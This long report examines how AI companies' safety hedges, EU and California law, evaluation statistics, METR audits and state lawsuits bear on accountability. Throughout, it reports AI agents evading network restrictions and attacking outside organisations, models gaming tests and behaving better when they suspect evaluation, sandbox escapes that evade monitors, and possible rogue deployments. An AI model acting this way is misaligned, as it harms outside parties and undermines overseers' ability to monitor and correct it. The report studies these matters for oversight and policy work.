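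Küsters, of the Centre for European Policy, a think tank, considers this a flaw in the law. Companies run their most demanding tests before release, so the exemption applies just when they know least about what a model will do. He points out that aviation authorities investigate accidents on test flights as well as on ordinary ones.

People who want the Act to apply can point to the exception for real-world testing. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told MLex that the law cannot create a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent leaves a controlled environment and operates in the real world.

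"Testing" usually means something planned, and nobody at OpenAI planned to test a model on Hugging Face. But if only planned tests count, the Act applies to a company that openly runs a careful field trial but not to one that accidentally loses control of its model. Outsiders need protection in both cases, and arguably more in the second.

Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns that the Act may cover a model even if its developer only uses it in-house. The Commission told MLex that internal use, including tests like these, might count as placing a model on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately.

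If the Commission adopted this view in general, companies would have duties for any sufficiently powerful model that their staff used to write code or do research, even without incidents like the summer's. The argument is stronger for such everyday work, which helps the company earn money, than for a test in an isolated environment, which is close to what the exemption describes.

The Commission could also focus on what the companies did before the incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Code gives this idea some support because, as ALLAI describes it, signatories should assess risks before major decisions such as a large training run, long before release. But the Code is a way of complying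 with the Act, so a court might refuse to use it to regulate activities that the Act exempts.

On the wording alone, Küsters has the stronger case for a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The exemption would help a company much less if it were testing a model it already sold. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, wants the Commission to explain its interpretation soon. He told MLex that judging each incident separately is "not enough for legal certainty," and that lawmakers would need to update the Act if the exemption proved very broad.

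Europe's reporting rule might not cover the Hugging Face break-in because it happened too early. California's law clearly applies to models in development, but the break-in might be too minor for its reporting rule, since it killed nobody and did far less than $1 billion in damage. If nobody is hurt, a developer must report an incident only if a model used deception against the developer to undermine the developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The rule also excludes evaluations designed to bring out this behavior. OpenAI's agents got around its network restrictions, but a lawyer could dispute whether they did so by deception and whether a hacking test is that kind of evaluation.

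### The Commission's inquiries

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026. MLex reported that by early September the Commission had taken its first regulatory step under the Act, sending requests for information to more than 30 AI companies worldwide.

In October, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use models. She did not name the companies, but *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic were among them. Both had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office considered these insufficient.

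Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. The Commission wanted more detail about the breaches and whether they had affected EU-based organizations. According to Stanciuc, a spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent the requests and was assessing the replies. If the Commission finds a violation, it can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. It would first have to explain why the testing exemption does not apply, and the company could challenge that explanation in court.

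## What do a passed test and a certificate not show?

A passed test shows how a model performed on certain tasks, with certain tools and a certain budget, but not that the model lacks a dangerous ability or will behave well once people use it. A certificate under a management standard shows even less about any particular model, because the auditor examines the company's procedures and does not have to test the model.

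### Why a capability test gives a lower bound

A model that completes a dangerous task in a test has shown it can do the task, but a model that fails may still be capable of it. The testers may not have found the right prompt, supplied the right tools or let it work for long enough. OpenAI therefore treats a one-time test as a lower bound on what the model can do.

In *More compute, more capability*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how much a model's computing budget affects its test results. It ran the same models on the same tasks with different limits on tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. A model can use a larger budget for one long attempt, in which it finds and fixes its own mistakes, or for several shorter ones.

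Models solved about 8% of AISI's narrow hacking tasks only when they had at least 10 million tokens, and some took up to 50 million. AISI also built a simulated network that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours to attack. No model completed that attack when limited to fewer than 30 million tokens.

AISI summarizes such results as a time horizon, which here means how long a human expert would need for tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. For the most capable models, the estimated horizon was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. If a company had set a capability threshold at tasks that take an expert eight hours, the same model would be far below it with the smaller token budget and well above it with the larger one.

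A test with a small token budget cuts off the longest tasks first, because those need the most tokens. AISI found that an agent's token use rises roughly in step with the time a person would need, from thousands of tokens for a minute of human work to millions for an hour and billions for a week. A serious cyberattack can take days or weeks of skilled work, so the tasks that such a test cuts off are the ones that matter most to a safety framework. The budget also changes how fast AI seems to be improving. For models from the past year, the improvement trend was about 60% steeper with the larger budget.

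MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reported these findings on July 3 and quoted AISI as saying that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive." Later that month, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that rising computing costs and the pace of new models were straining evaluators. Well-funded attackers may be able to spend more on one target than an evaluator can spend on a whole set of tasks. As tokens get cheaper, attackers with less money can do the same.

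A larger computing budget does not always improve a model's score. On a set of health questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running its code. A low score is better evidence of a real limit if it has stopped rising as the budget grows, though a new tool or prompt could still raise it. Evaluators also have to cap the budget somewhere, and AISI notes that setting it too high means paying for tokens that add nothing.

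Tests can also overestimate a model's abilities. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which dates from before February 2025, warns that this may happen if testers tune their methods on the same tasks they use for the final score. A model that solves hacking puzzles may also do worse against a company that is watching its network. The lower bound therefore applies to tasks like those in the test, and conclusions about real attacks need further evidence.

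AISI set a good example by stating a result with its limits. It estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at hacking tasks that take experts 16 minutes. The estimate applies to tasks run in AISI's own setup with 2.5 million tokens each, "so long as they are similar to those in our narrow cyber suite."

### The arithmetic of a clean result

Other tests look for failures, such as a model giving someone instructions for a weapon. Suppose testers run 300 independent trials and find no failures. If the model's true failure rate is p, the chance of a clean result is (1 − p) multiplied by itself 300 times. To find the highest rate that is still consistent with the result at 95% confidence, set that chance to 5%:

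(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The true failure rate could therefore be about 1%. If people use the model a million times in the same way, it could fail up to 10,000 times. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three, which puts the upper limit on the failure rate at about 3 divided by n after n clean trials.

| Independent trials without a failure | Highest failure rate consistent with the result (95% confidence) | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
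|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

The real rate may be far below the limit, or even zero, but 300 trials cannot distinguish between these cases. A model that fails once in 1,000 uses has about a 74% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure.

The incidents of 2026 show how rare a serious failure can be. Anthropic's first review found six harmful runs among 141,006. At that rate, a test of 300 runs would find no harmful runs almost 99% of the time, and testers would need about 70,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

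The calculation also requires independent trials. If testers try 30 prompts ten times each, and every prompt either always works or never does, they learn only as much as they would from 30 trials. The upper limit is then 9.5%, even though the testers can truthfully report 300 trials.

Attackers increase the risk because they choose their prompts deliberately. Someone who tries 100 different prompts, each with an independent 1% chance of getting past a model's safeguards, will succeed at least once about 63% of the time. A company can reduce this risk by banning accounts that keep trying or by adding a separate filter. If the filter independently caught 99% of the failures, it would cut 10,000 failures to 100. Whether 100 is acceptable depends on how severe the failures are, which could range from rude replies to working instructions for a nerve agent.

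### When a model suspects that it is in a test

All of this assumes that a model behaves the same way in a test as in ordinary use. That assumption has become harder to defend. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs of one pre-release test.

A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without believing it, and a model that believes it may still behave normally. But the earlier calculation shows how much could depend on this figure. If the model considered the possibility in 96% of 300 clean trials, only 12 would remain in which it did not. If the other 288 gave no evidence of how the model acts when it suspects nothing, the upper limit on the failure rate would rise from 1% to about 22%, or 220,000 failures in a million uses.

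This is the most pessimistic reading, since the testers almost certainly learn something from the 288 trials. To know how much, they have to measure whether suspicion changes what the model does.

One small experiment suggests that a model may cheat less when it is told it is being tested. In a couple of days' work reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task on which they could cheat. In some runs, the prompt opened with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behavior. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. The earlier Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% without it and 53% with it. The experiment used one artificial environment, and peralice calls the results very tentative. If they hold up more widely, a recognizable test could make a model's cheating rate look about a fifth of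 what it is otherwise.

Anthropic has looked for the same effect inside its models. Cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses the system card for Mythos 5.2, for which Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal states during automated audits. A judge model found that awareness of being tested had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. Cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how much the behavior changed, or even in which direction.

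An audit is too optimistic if the model behaves better because it suspects a test, but it may be too pessimistic if the model behaves worse because it thinks nothing is real.

Mythos 5 seemed at first to be a case of the latter when it attacked a real software project during AISI's tests in July. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its reasons were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar problems in models from other companies.

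They recommend that evaluators treat bad behavior as important evidence even when the model seems to think it is in a simulation. Otherwise a company could dismiss almost any alarming result by saying the model knew it was a test. A model that behaves badly when it suspects a test has still shown that it can talk itself into harmful actions. Good results should not be given the same weight, since the model may have behaved well only because it noticed the test.

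Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. The newer models may have been trained better, or they may have been better at recognizing an evaluation. Repeating the same test cannot settle this, because the models would behave well in it under either explanation.

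If tests before release are inconclusive, companies can monitor what models do in use. But *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

According to the Chinese news site ifeng, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The previous best was problems that would take about six minutes. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning cannot check reasoning that the model does not write down.

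In another experiment, AISI told models to try to escape from a simulated sandbox, an environment that limits what they can reach, while a monitor checked only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, a version of Mythos 5.2 without its usual safeguards escaped undetected in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% overall. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly when bad behavior is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning.

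### What evaluators decline to conclude

AISI's most general disclaimer came in *Early lessons*, which called the science "too nascent" for independent tests to certify that a system is safe. It described a test as a snapshot, and added that a low score in one area of hacking is not enough to judge how much a model could help in another. AISI's quickest tests took a few days but gave low confidence that testers had found the most a model could do. The most thorough tests could take several weeks.

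The US government's counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In December 2024, when it was still called the US AI Safety Institute, it tested OpenAI's o1 model jointly with AISI. The two institutes called their findings preliminary because they had limited time and resources.

Even a count of bad behavior can be a lower bound. When AISI used an automated monitor to look for models cheating on its tests, it warned that the monitor might miss some cases. In one case, AISI had accidentally set a task that was impossible to solve, and the model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's testing systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage.

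In February 2026, Anthropic admitted that ruling out that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached its threshold for automated research was more subjective than it would like. The model did so well on most of the automated tests of AI research that they no longer helped to rule this out. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. The employees knew the model well, but their opinions are not a measurement that outsiders can repeat, and they work for the company whose obligations depended on the answer.

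Anthropic's later risk assessment still rests partly on judgment. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic argues that severe, undetected misalignment across a model's behavior is "very unlikely," but it lists several ways the wider assessment could be wrong. Models may suspect they are being tested more often than the company believes, their abilities or inclinations may change suddenly as they grow, and some misalignment that appears only in particular situations may be harder to find than the company expects. These limitations are serious because they concern the evidence Anthropic uses to call the risk low.

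METR faces the same difficulty. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, the writer Ajeya Cotra (2026) worries more broadly that people who talk about "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies are getting ahead of the science. Researchers have no settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. When a company reports good scores on alignment benchmarks, it is hard to tell whether training taught the model to behave well or only to score well on them.

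### METR's report on four companies

METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covers February 16 to March 16, 2026, is one of the fullest outside assessments so far, and METR disclosed the assessment's limits in unusual detail. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, and shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report.

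METR assessed whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment," a group of agents that run on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission. It examined evidence of means, motive and opportunity, and concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment but lacked the means to make one highly robust against efforts to find it and shut it down. METR applied this conclusion only to the period it assessed, expected the situation to change substantially within months, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

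The companies had no right to approve the public report, and METR considers this a meaningful improvement on some earlier agreements. METR sent them a draft as notice a week before publication and made only minor edits in response. But METR writes that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability," and gives several reasons.

Any company could withdraw without public notice until it had approved the release of its non-public information. Readers of the report can therefore see that four companies stayed, but not whether a fifth joined and left. If a fifth company had taken part, had the worst monitoring of the group, and withdrawn, the public report could have looked the same, and the industry would have seemed safer than it was.

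Companies could also redact or anonymize non-public information about themselves. METR noted a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgment it admits was subjective. Some interesting details that supported its main claims were removed without a note. METR also set "a relatively high bar" for objecting to a redaction.

METR depends on good relations with the companies and admits that this affected its choices. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it considered "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to our core assessment." An evaluator without those relationships might also drop a weak and irrelevant claim, but readers cannot check whether these claims were weak, and METR had an incentive to judge that they were. METR also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies, so the report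 does little to help a customer or regulator who wants to know which of the four is the most careful.

One reader of METR's online summary commented that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." This is largely true while such assessments remain voluntary. Still, despite the companies' influence, METR published the finding that their agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment. It stands by its conclusions even with the limits it disclosed.

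In a June progress report for its supporters, METR (2026) wrote that the project could bound the risk "without the caveats needed by previous projects." METR had seen enough evidence to be more confident in its own conclusion, but the long list of caveats still applied to the public, which had to trust METR's account of that evidence and its decisions about what to leave out.

### How this compares with a financial audit

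METR calls its note on missing information a redaction summary statement, and calls the statement "qualified" when important material is missing. Auditors use the same word. They give an unmodified, or clean, opinion when they find that a company's accounts are fair, and a qualified opinion when the accounts are fair except for an important problem that affects only part of them. If they cannot get enough evidence and the gap might affect the accounts as a whole, they issue a disclaimer of opinion and draw no conclusion.

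METR's statement for February and March is similar in form to an auditor's qualified opinion. It says that, "Except where explicitly noted in the report," no redacted information was important to METR's conclusions. But an auditor who qualifies an opinion for lack of evidence has not seen that evidence, whereas METR usually has seen it and cannot show it to anyone else.

The difference became important in November 2026, when Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible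 interpretations.

METR reached a conclusion, so this was not a disclaimer of opinion. But other experts had no chance to interpret the evidence themselves, and if experts could plausibly read it in several ways, they might have disagreed with METR.

METR's terms also vary between projects. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assesses part of the August report for METR, under older terms that let Anthropic veto publication. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight.

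| METR's work in 2026 | What the companies could do | What METR disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, on four companies | Leave silently at first, and redact their own non-public information | Redactions it considered highly relevant, but not all the others |
| Review of Anthropic's section on misalignment | Veto the review or redact any part of it | No redactions, and only minor changes after Anthropic's feedback |
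| Review of Anthropic's section on automated research | Redact non-public information | A description of every redaction important to its conclusions |
| Assessment of AI research at Anthropic in October | Redact non-public information | Anthropic had redacted most of the most informative evidence |

A reader who sees only "reviewed by METR" would miss these differences. The review with no redactions also used the least information, so a lack of redactions does not by itself show that a review was thorough.

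A review may also apply to only one version of a document. METR (2026) reviewed the February 11 version of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, then a revised version it received on March 3. METR expected the public version to be updated to match the revision, and promised a new review if the changes affected its opinions.

Readers of financial accounts don't see all of an auditor's evidence either. They trust the opinion partly because auditors follow published standards, hold licenses, face inspections and can be sued. They would also learn if an auditor left a company listed in the United States, because the company must report the change within four business days. AI evaluators have no comparable system, and in METR's pilot a company could end the work without the public finding out.

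Cotra's argument about immature science also applies here. Accountants broadly agree on how to count a company's cash, so a reader can accept the result without seeing the bank statements. But there is no agreed way yet to measure the risk of losing control of an AI system, so readers need to see the evidence more than they would in a financial audit, and redactions do more harm.

An outside review can still correct a misleading impression. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in the private version of its August report than in the public one that the acceleration was below a factor of two. The private version included the sentence "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two." An auditor might similarly object to accounts that were entirely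 accurate but misleading. Without METR's access, the public would probably not have learned that the two versions differed. Anthropic's policy now provides for outside review in some circumstances, so such corrections may become more common.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework leave to the company

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers an AI management system "within the context of an organization." Such a system is a set of policies, responsibilities and procedures. The auditor checks, for example, whether the company has assigned responsibility for AI risks, assessed those risks by a defined process, audited itself and corrected the problems it found. The standard sets no maximum failure rate for a model and no limit on its hacking ability.

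The company also decides much of what the auditor checks. It defines the scope of its management system, which may leave out some products or departments, and sets the criteria for which risks are acceptable. It must consider a list of controls in an annex to the standard, but can omit some if it gives its reasons in a statement of applicability. A reader can find out what a certificate covers by asking for that statement and the scope printed on the certificate.

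Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had earned this certification. A year later, one of its agents took harmful action against an outside organization during a test, and Anthropic did not find out until the summer. This does not show that the auditor made a mistake. A company with a sound process for managing risk can still set up one test badly, just as a factory with a certified quality system can produce a faulty part. Repeated failures would be stronger evidence that the process did not work. When a failure does happen, a good management system should lead the company to investigate and fix the cause.

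The AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) comes with no certificate. It describes how an organization can govern, map, measure and manage its AI risks, but it "does not prescribe risk tolerance," which NIST defines as an organization's readiness to bear risk to achieve its objectives.

Suppose one company accepts a 1-in-1,000 chance per year that a model will cause a disaster, and another accepts only 1 in a million. Both could follow NIST's framework carefully, document every step and reach opposite decisions about the same model. NIST had good reasons not to set a limit, since it wrote for hospitals, banks and small software firms as well as for the developers of the most powerful models. It advises organizations to stop developing and deploying a system that poses catastrophic risks until they can manage those risks sufficiently,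 but it leaves them to decide what counts as sufficient.

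## What legal effect do the hedges have?

A hedge limits what a company has promised, and therefore usually what a regulator can punish. It gives less protection against a claim that the company misled people. California's SB 53, consumer-protection law, and the rules on what companies tell investors can all give a voluntary policy legal force.

### How California enforces a company's own policy

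The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lets the state fine a large developer for failing to comply with its own published framework, even though the developer chose most of the framework's contents.

The law also bars developers of the models it covers from making "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk from those models or about how they manage it. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they have carried out or complied with their frameworks. A wrong date in a report would probably not be material, but a false claim to have tested a model for hacking ability probably would be.

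These bans do not apply to a statement that was both made in good faith and "reasonable under the circumstances." If an executive sincerely announces that a model's safeguards have held, without reading the reports that they failed, the statement is made in good faith but is probably not reasonable. If competent testers had missed a flaw, the exception would probably protect the company.

The exception covers only statements. A company that promised to test every model and forgot one has broken its framework, however honest the mistake.

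Penalties depend on severity, up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for them. A California State Assembly analysis shows that amendments to the bill added the good-faith exception and cut the maximum from $10 million. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes. The law has no rule for counting violations, so a company that broke the same requirement for five models might face one fine or five.

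The Attorney General also has to find out about a breach, and most of the evidence is inside the company. SB 53 therefore protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation. If such an employee shows that reporting contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. A company may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

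Hedges matter because they change what the Attorney General would have to prove. The wording in this table is invented.

| Wording in a framework | What would probably count as a breach |
|---|---|
| "We will test every new model for hacking ability before release." | Releasing one model without the test |
| "We will test new models as appropriate." (reservation) | Skipping a test when no reasonable person would have |
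| "We will test new models if our main rivals do." (condition) | Skipping the test after the rivals had all run it |
| "Our tests may miss some abilities." (limit of evidence) | Nothing by itself, though the company must still run any tests it promised |
| "This framework does not cover internal use." (exclusion) | Publishing the framework, because the law requires it to cover risks from internal use |

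A company may also keep the right to change its framework. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days.

SB 53 thus gives companies a reason to promise less, since a vague promise is hard to break. The legislature limited this incentive by listing ten topics that every large developer's framework must address. But the framework only has to describe how the company "approaches" each topic, and a company can do that in general terms.

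### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

An early dispute over these rules concerned a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of breaking its Preparedness Framework and therefore the law (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

OpenAI had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity. The framework called for special safeguards at that level against misaligned behavior, such as deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

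OpenAI replied that they were necessary only when High cybersecurity ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, and that its tests and experts had found no such autonomy in the model. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the safety report it published with the model.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, answered that the text did not look ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. It also doubted that OpenAI could rule out long-range autonomy, because an earlier, less capable model had led the benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

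This last objection is strong. On OpenAI's reading, a safeguard in its framework depended on long-range autonomy, which the company admitted it had no definitive way to measure. It relied on substitute tests, and in 2025 it had moved long-range autonomy to its research categories.

The *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* says that OpenAI lacked "definitive evidence" that the model had reached the High threshold for cybersecurity but treated it as High anyway. OpenAI was also uncertain about the model's autonomy but did not take the same precaution there, where treating the model as more capable would have required the extra safeguards.

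A court would first have to decide what the framework meant. Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, which would favor the Midas Project, but a framework is not a contract. SB 53 requires courts to interpret the law liberally to achieve its purposes, but it has no rule for interpreting a company's framework. If OpenAI's reading was wrong, the company broke its framework even if it believed that reading. The good-faith exception could help OpenAI only against a separate charge that its claims of compliance were misleading. OpenAI could then point out that it had published its interpretation with the model.

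The California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, found the alleged breach especially embarrassing because the law requires so little. He summarized the requirement as "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly about it."

### Why companies keep two documents

The Midas Project based its complaint on the Preparedness Framework. Three months later, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework and named that document as its framework under SB 53. A similar complaint today would have to show a breach of the newer document, or argue that the older one is still part of OpenAI's SB 53 framework. That argument has some support, because OpenAI writes that the two "together describe OpenAI's practices."

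The newer document would be harder to breach in the same way. It promises "appropriate safety mitigations" and says that OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, but OpenAI judges what is appropriate and acceptable.

Anthropic separated its documents earlier. In December 2025, it published a Frontier Compliance Framework, which it calls its compliance framework for SB 53 and other rules in its summary of voluntary commitments.

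| | Voluntary policy | Legal framework |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's documents | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
| OpenAI's stated purpose | To manage the most serious risks, sometimes beyond what the law requires | To meet "baseline legal requirements" |
| Anthropic's documents | Responsible Scaling Policy | Frontier Compliance Framework |
| Anthropic's stated purpose | To set out best practice, even where it differs from the law | To comply with SB 53 and other rules |
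| Fine under SB 53 for failing to follow it | Unlikely, unless a court treats it as part of the legal framework | Up to $1 million per violation |

Anthropic's legal framework covers several risks that have no threshold of their own in its voluntary policy: cyberattacks, nuclear and radiological weapons, and harmful manipulation. It also sorts models into tiers by their abilities in each area. The list has grown since Anthropic introduced the framework in December 2025, when its description did not mention manipulation. The July 2026 summary did. European rules are a likely reason, as with OpenAI's framework.

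Keeping the voluntary policy separate from the legal framework gives both companies more freedom. OpenAI can use its own definition of severe harm and apply its voluntary policy to models below the legal computing threshold. Anthropic can keep its voluntary policy focused on its highest-priority risks. SB 53's requirement to justify changes applies to the legal framework, so both companies can probably revise their voluntary policies without meeting it.

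The hedges may also benefit the public, because an ambitious public goal that a company sometimes misses can be more useful than a modest one it always meets. If a company risked a fine whenever it missed a goal, its lawyers would probably remove the ambitious ones, perhaps including Anthropic's plan to attempt unusually difficult security projects.

Readers can no longer assume that the best-known promises are the enforceable ones. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025, it wrote that developers would be accountable for the commitments in their frameworks "or face monetary penalties." It gave its Responsible Scaling Policy as an example of the existing practices that the law would formalize. This suggested that the policy itself would become enforceable, but Anthropic then wrote a different document to serve as its enforceable framework.

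SB 53's ban on misleading statements also applies to a company's voluntary policy, because it covers what a developer says about managing catastrophic risk in any document, speech or blog post. Anthropic could violate the law by falsely claiming to have completed a security project on its voluntary roadmap. It would not violate the ban if it failed to complete the project and said so.

### What terms of service can and cannot exclude

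Most chatbot users never read a safety framework, but they do accept the company's terms of service. These terms commonly provide the service "as is," meaning the company gives no warranty that the service will be accurate, reliable or suitable for a particular purpose. They also cap the amount a user can recover in court and warn users to check important answers.

Suppose a company caps its liability at $100 or what the customer paid in the past year, whichever is greater. A customer who pays $20 a month relies on a wrong answer about tax and loses $30,000. If the cap holds, that customer can recover at most $240, and someone using the free version can recover at most $100.

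Warnings about accuracy leave users with some of the work of preventing harm. In a longer version of the GPT-5.3-Codex system card, OpenAI tells users to "review outputs carefully" and allow only trusted sites when they give its coding agent internet access. This is reasonable advice for a programmer, who can read the code and run it. It helps less when someone asks a model a question because they can't judge the answer themselves.

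A contract generally binds only the people who agreed to it. If an AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers, the hospital can sue regardless of the terms the agent's user accepted. Those terms also don't bind a state attorney general enforcing consumer law. In many places, children can cancel contracts they made while underage.

The law also limits which liabilities a company can exclude, even toward people who agreed to the exclusion. California does not let a company use a contract to avoid liability for its own fraud or deliberate harm. In Britain, a business cannot exclude liability to a consumer for death or injury caused by its negligence.

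Terms of service protect a company least in the disasters that safety frameworks are about, because most victims of a chemical attack or a cyberattack on a power grid would never have agreed to the terms. Those victims could sue for the full amount of their losses, though they would still have to prove that the company was legally responsible.

### The states' suits against OpenAI

Consumer-protection law applies to what a company tells its customers, wherever the statement appears. Courts generally ask whether a statement would probably mislead a reasonable customer about something that matters to them. In many states, a company can break the law without intending to deceive anyone.

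On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The *Complaint* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) opens by citing OpenAI's page on parental controls and disputing it with the words "Not so." In its announcement, the office accused OpenAI of concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings while marketing ChatGPT to the public, including children.

Eight more states sued OpenAI in their own courts on October 14. According to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), they allege that OpenAI misled people into thinking that ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing while undermining safety in pursuit of profit. They say that the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia and coached people to harm themselves or others. They also cite agents that hacked into other companies. *Eight States Sue OpenAI,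 Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) quotes Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, as saying that "OpenAI claims ChatGPT is safe" while it does such things.

OpenAI answered that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that "no system can be perfect." It said it would keep adding safeguards and wanted to work with the states on industry-wide rules.

The outcome may depend on exactly what OpenAI told customers. Courts often treat vague praise such as "industry-leading" as ordinary advertising that nobody can prove false. A claim that a particular control blocks a particular kind of conversation is easier to test. To prove that OpenAI hid a danger, the states will also have to show what it knew or should have known.

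OpenAI's published hedges could help either side. The company can argue that it did not hide its models' failures, because it described them in system cards. The states can reply that few parents read a system card, and that accurate details in one document do not necessarily correct a misleading impression in another. They could also use the system cards to show that OpenAI knew about a problem when it advertised the product.

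The states' allegations may all concern events before August 2026, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger protections. The states doubt that the current version is any safer, and the watchdog group Common Sense Media found that some of its protections did not work as intended. Even a new version that works well would not show that OpenAI's earlier claims were true.

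These suits could cost OpenAI much more than a fine under SB 53. Arkansas wants $10,000 per violation (Stan, 2026, *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety*). If a court counted one violation for each of 100,000 users, the total would be $1 billion. In August, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement of claims by nearly every state over children's safety on its platforms.

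Arkansas also wants a pause on testing advanced models. Under SB 53, California's Attorney General can seek only a fine, not a pause, against a company that breaks its framework. Arkansas would have to persuade a court that a pause is a suitable remedy when a company misleads its customers, which may be difficult.

PPC Land reports that Florida's ten-count complaint includes claims of negligence and strict liability as well as deception. Under strict liability, a company can be responsible for a defective product even if it was careful. In a negligence case, a safety framework can become evidence. If a company wrote that a precaution was necessary and then skipped it, a jury may conclude that it was careless, though breaking an internal policy does not prove negligence by itself.

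Following a framework does not give a company immunity. SB 53 leaves other legal claims intact, and in June 2026 Anthropic proposed the same approach for a federal law. Under its proposal, compliance would not create "immunity, a safe harbor, or a presumption against liability" under state law.

### What Anthropic told investors

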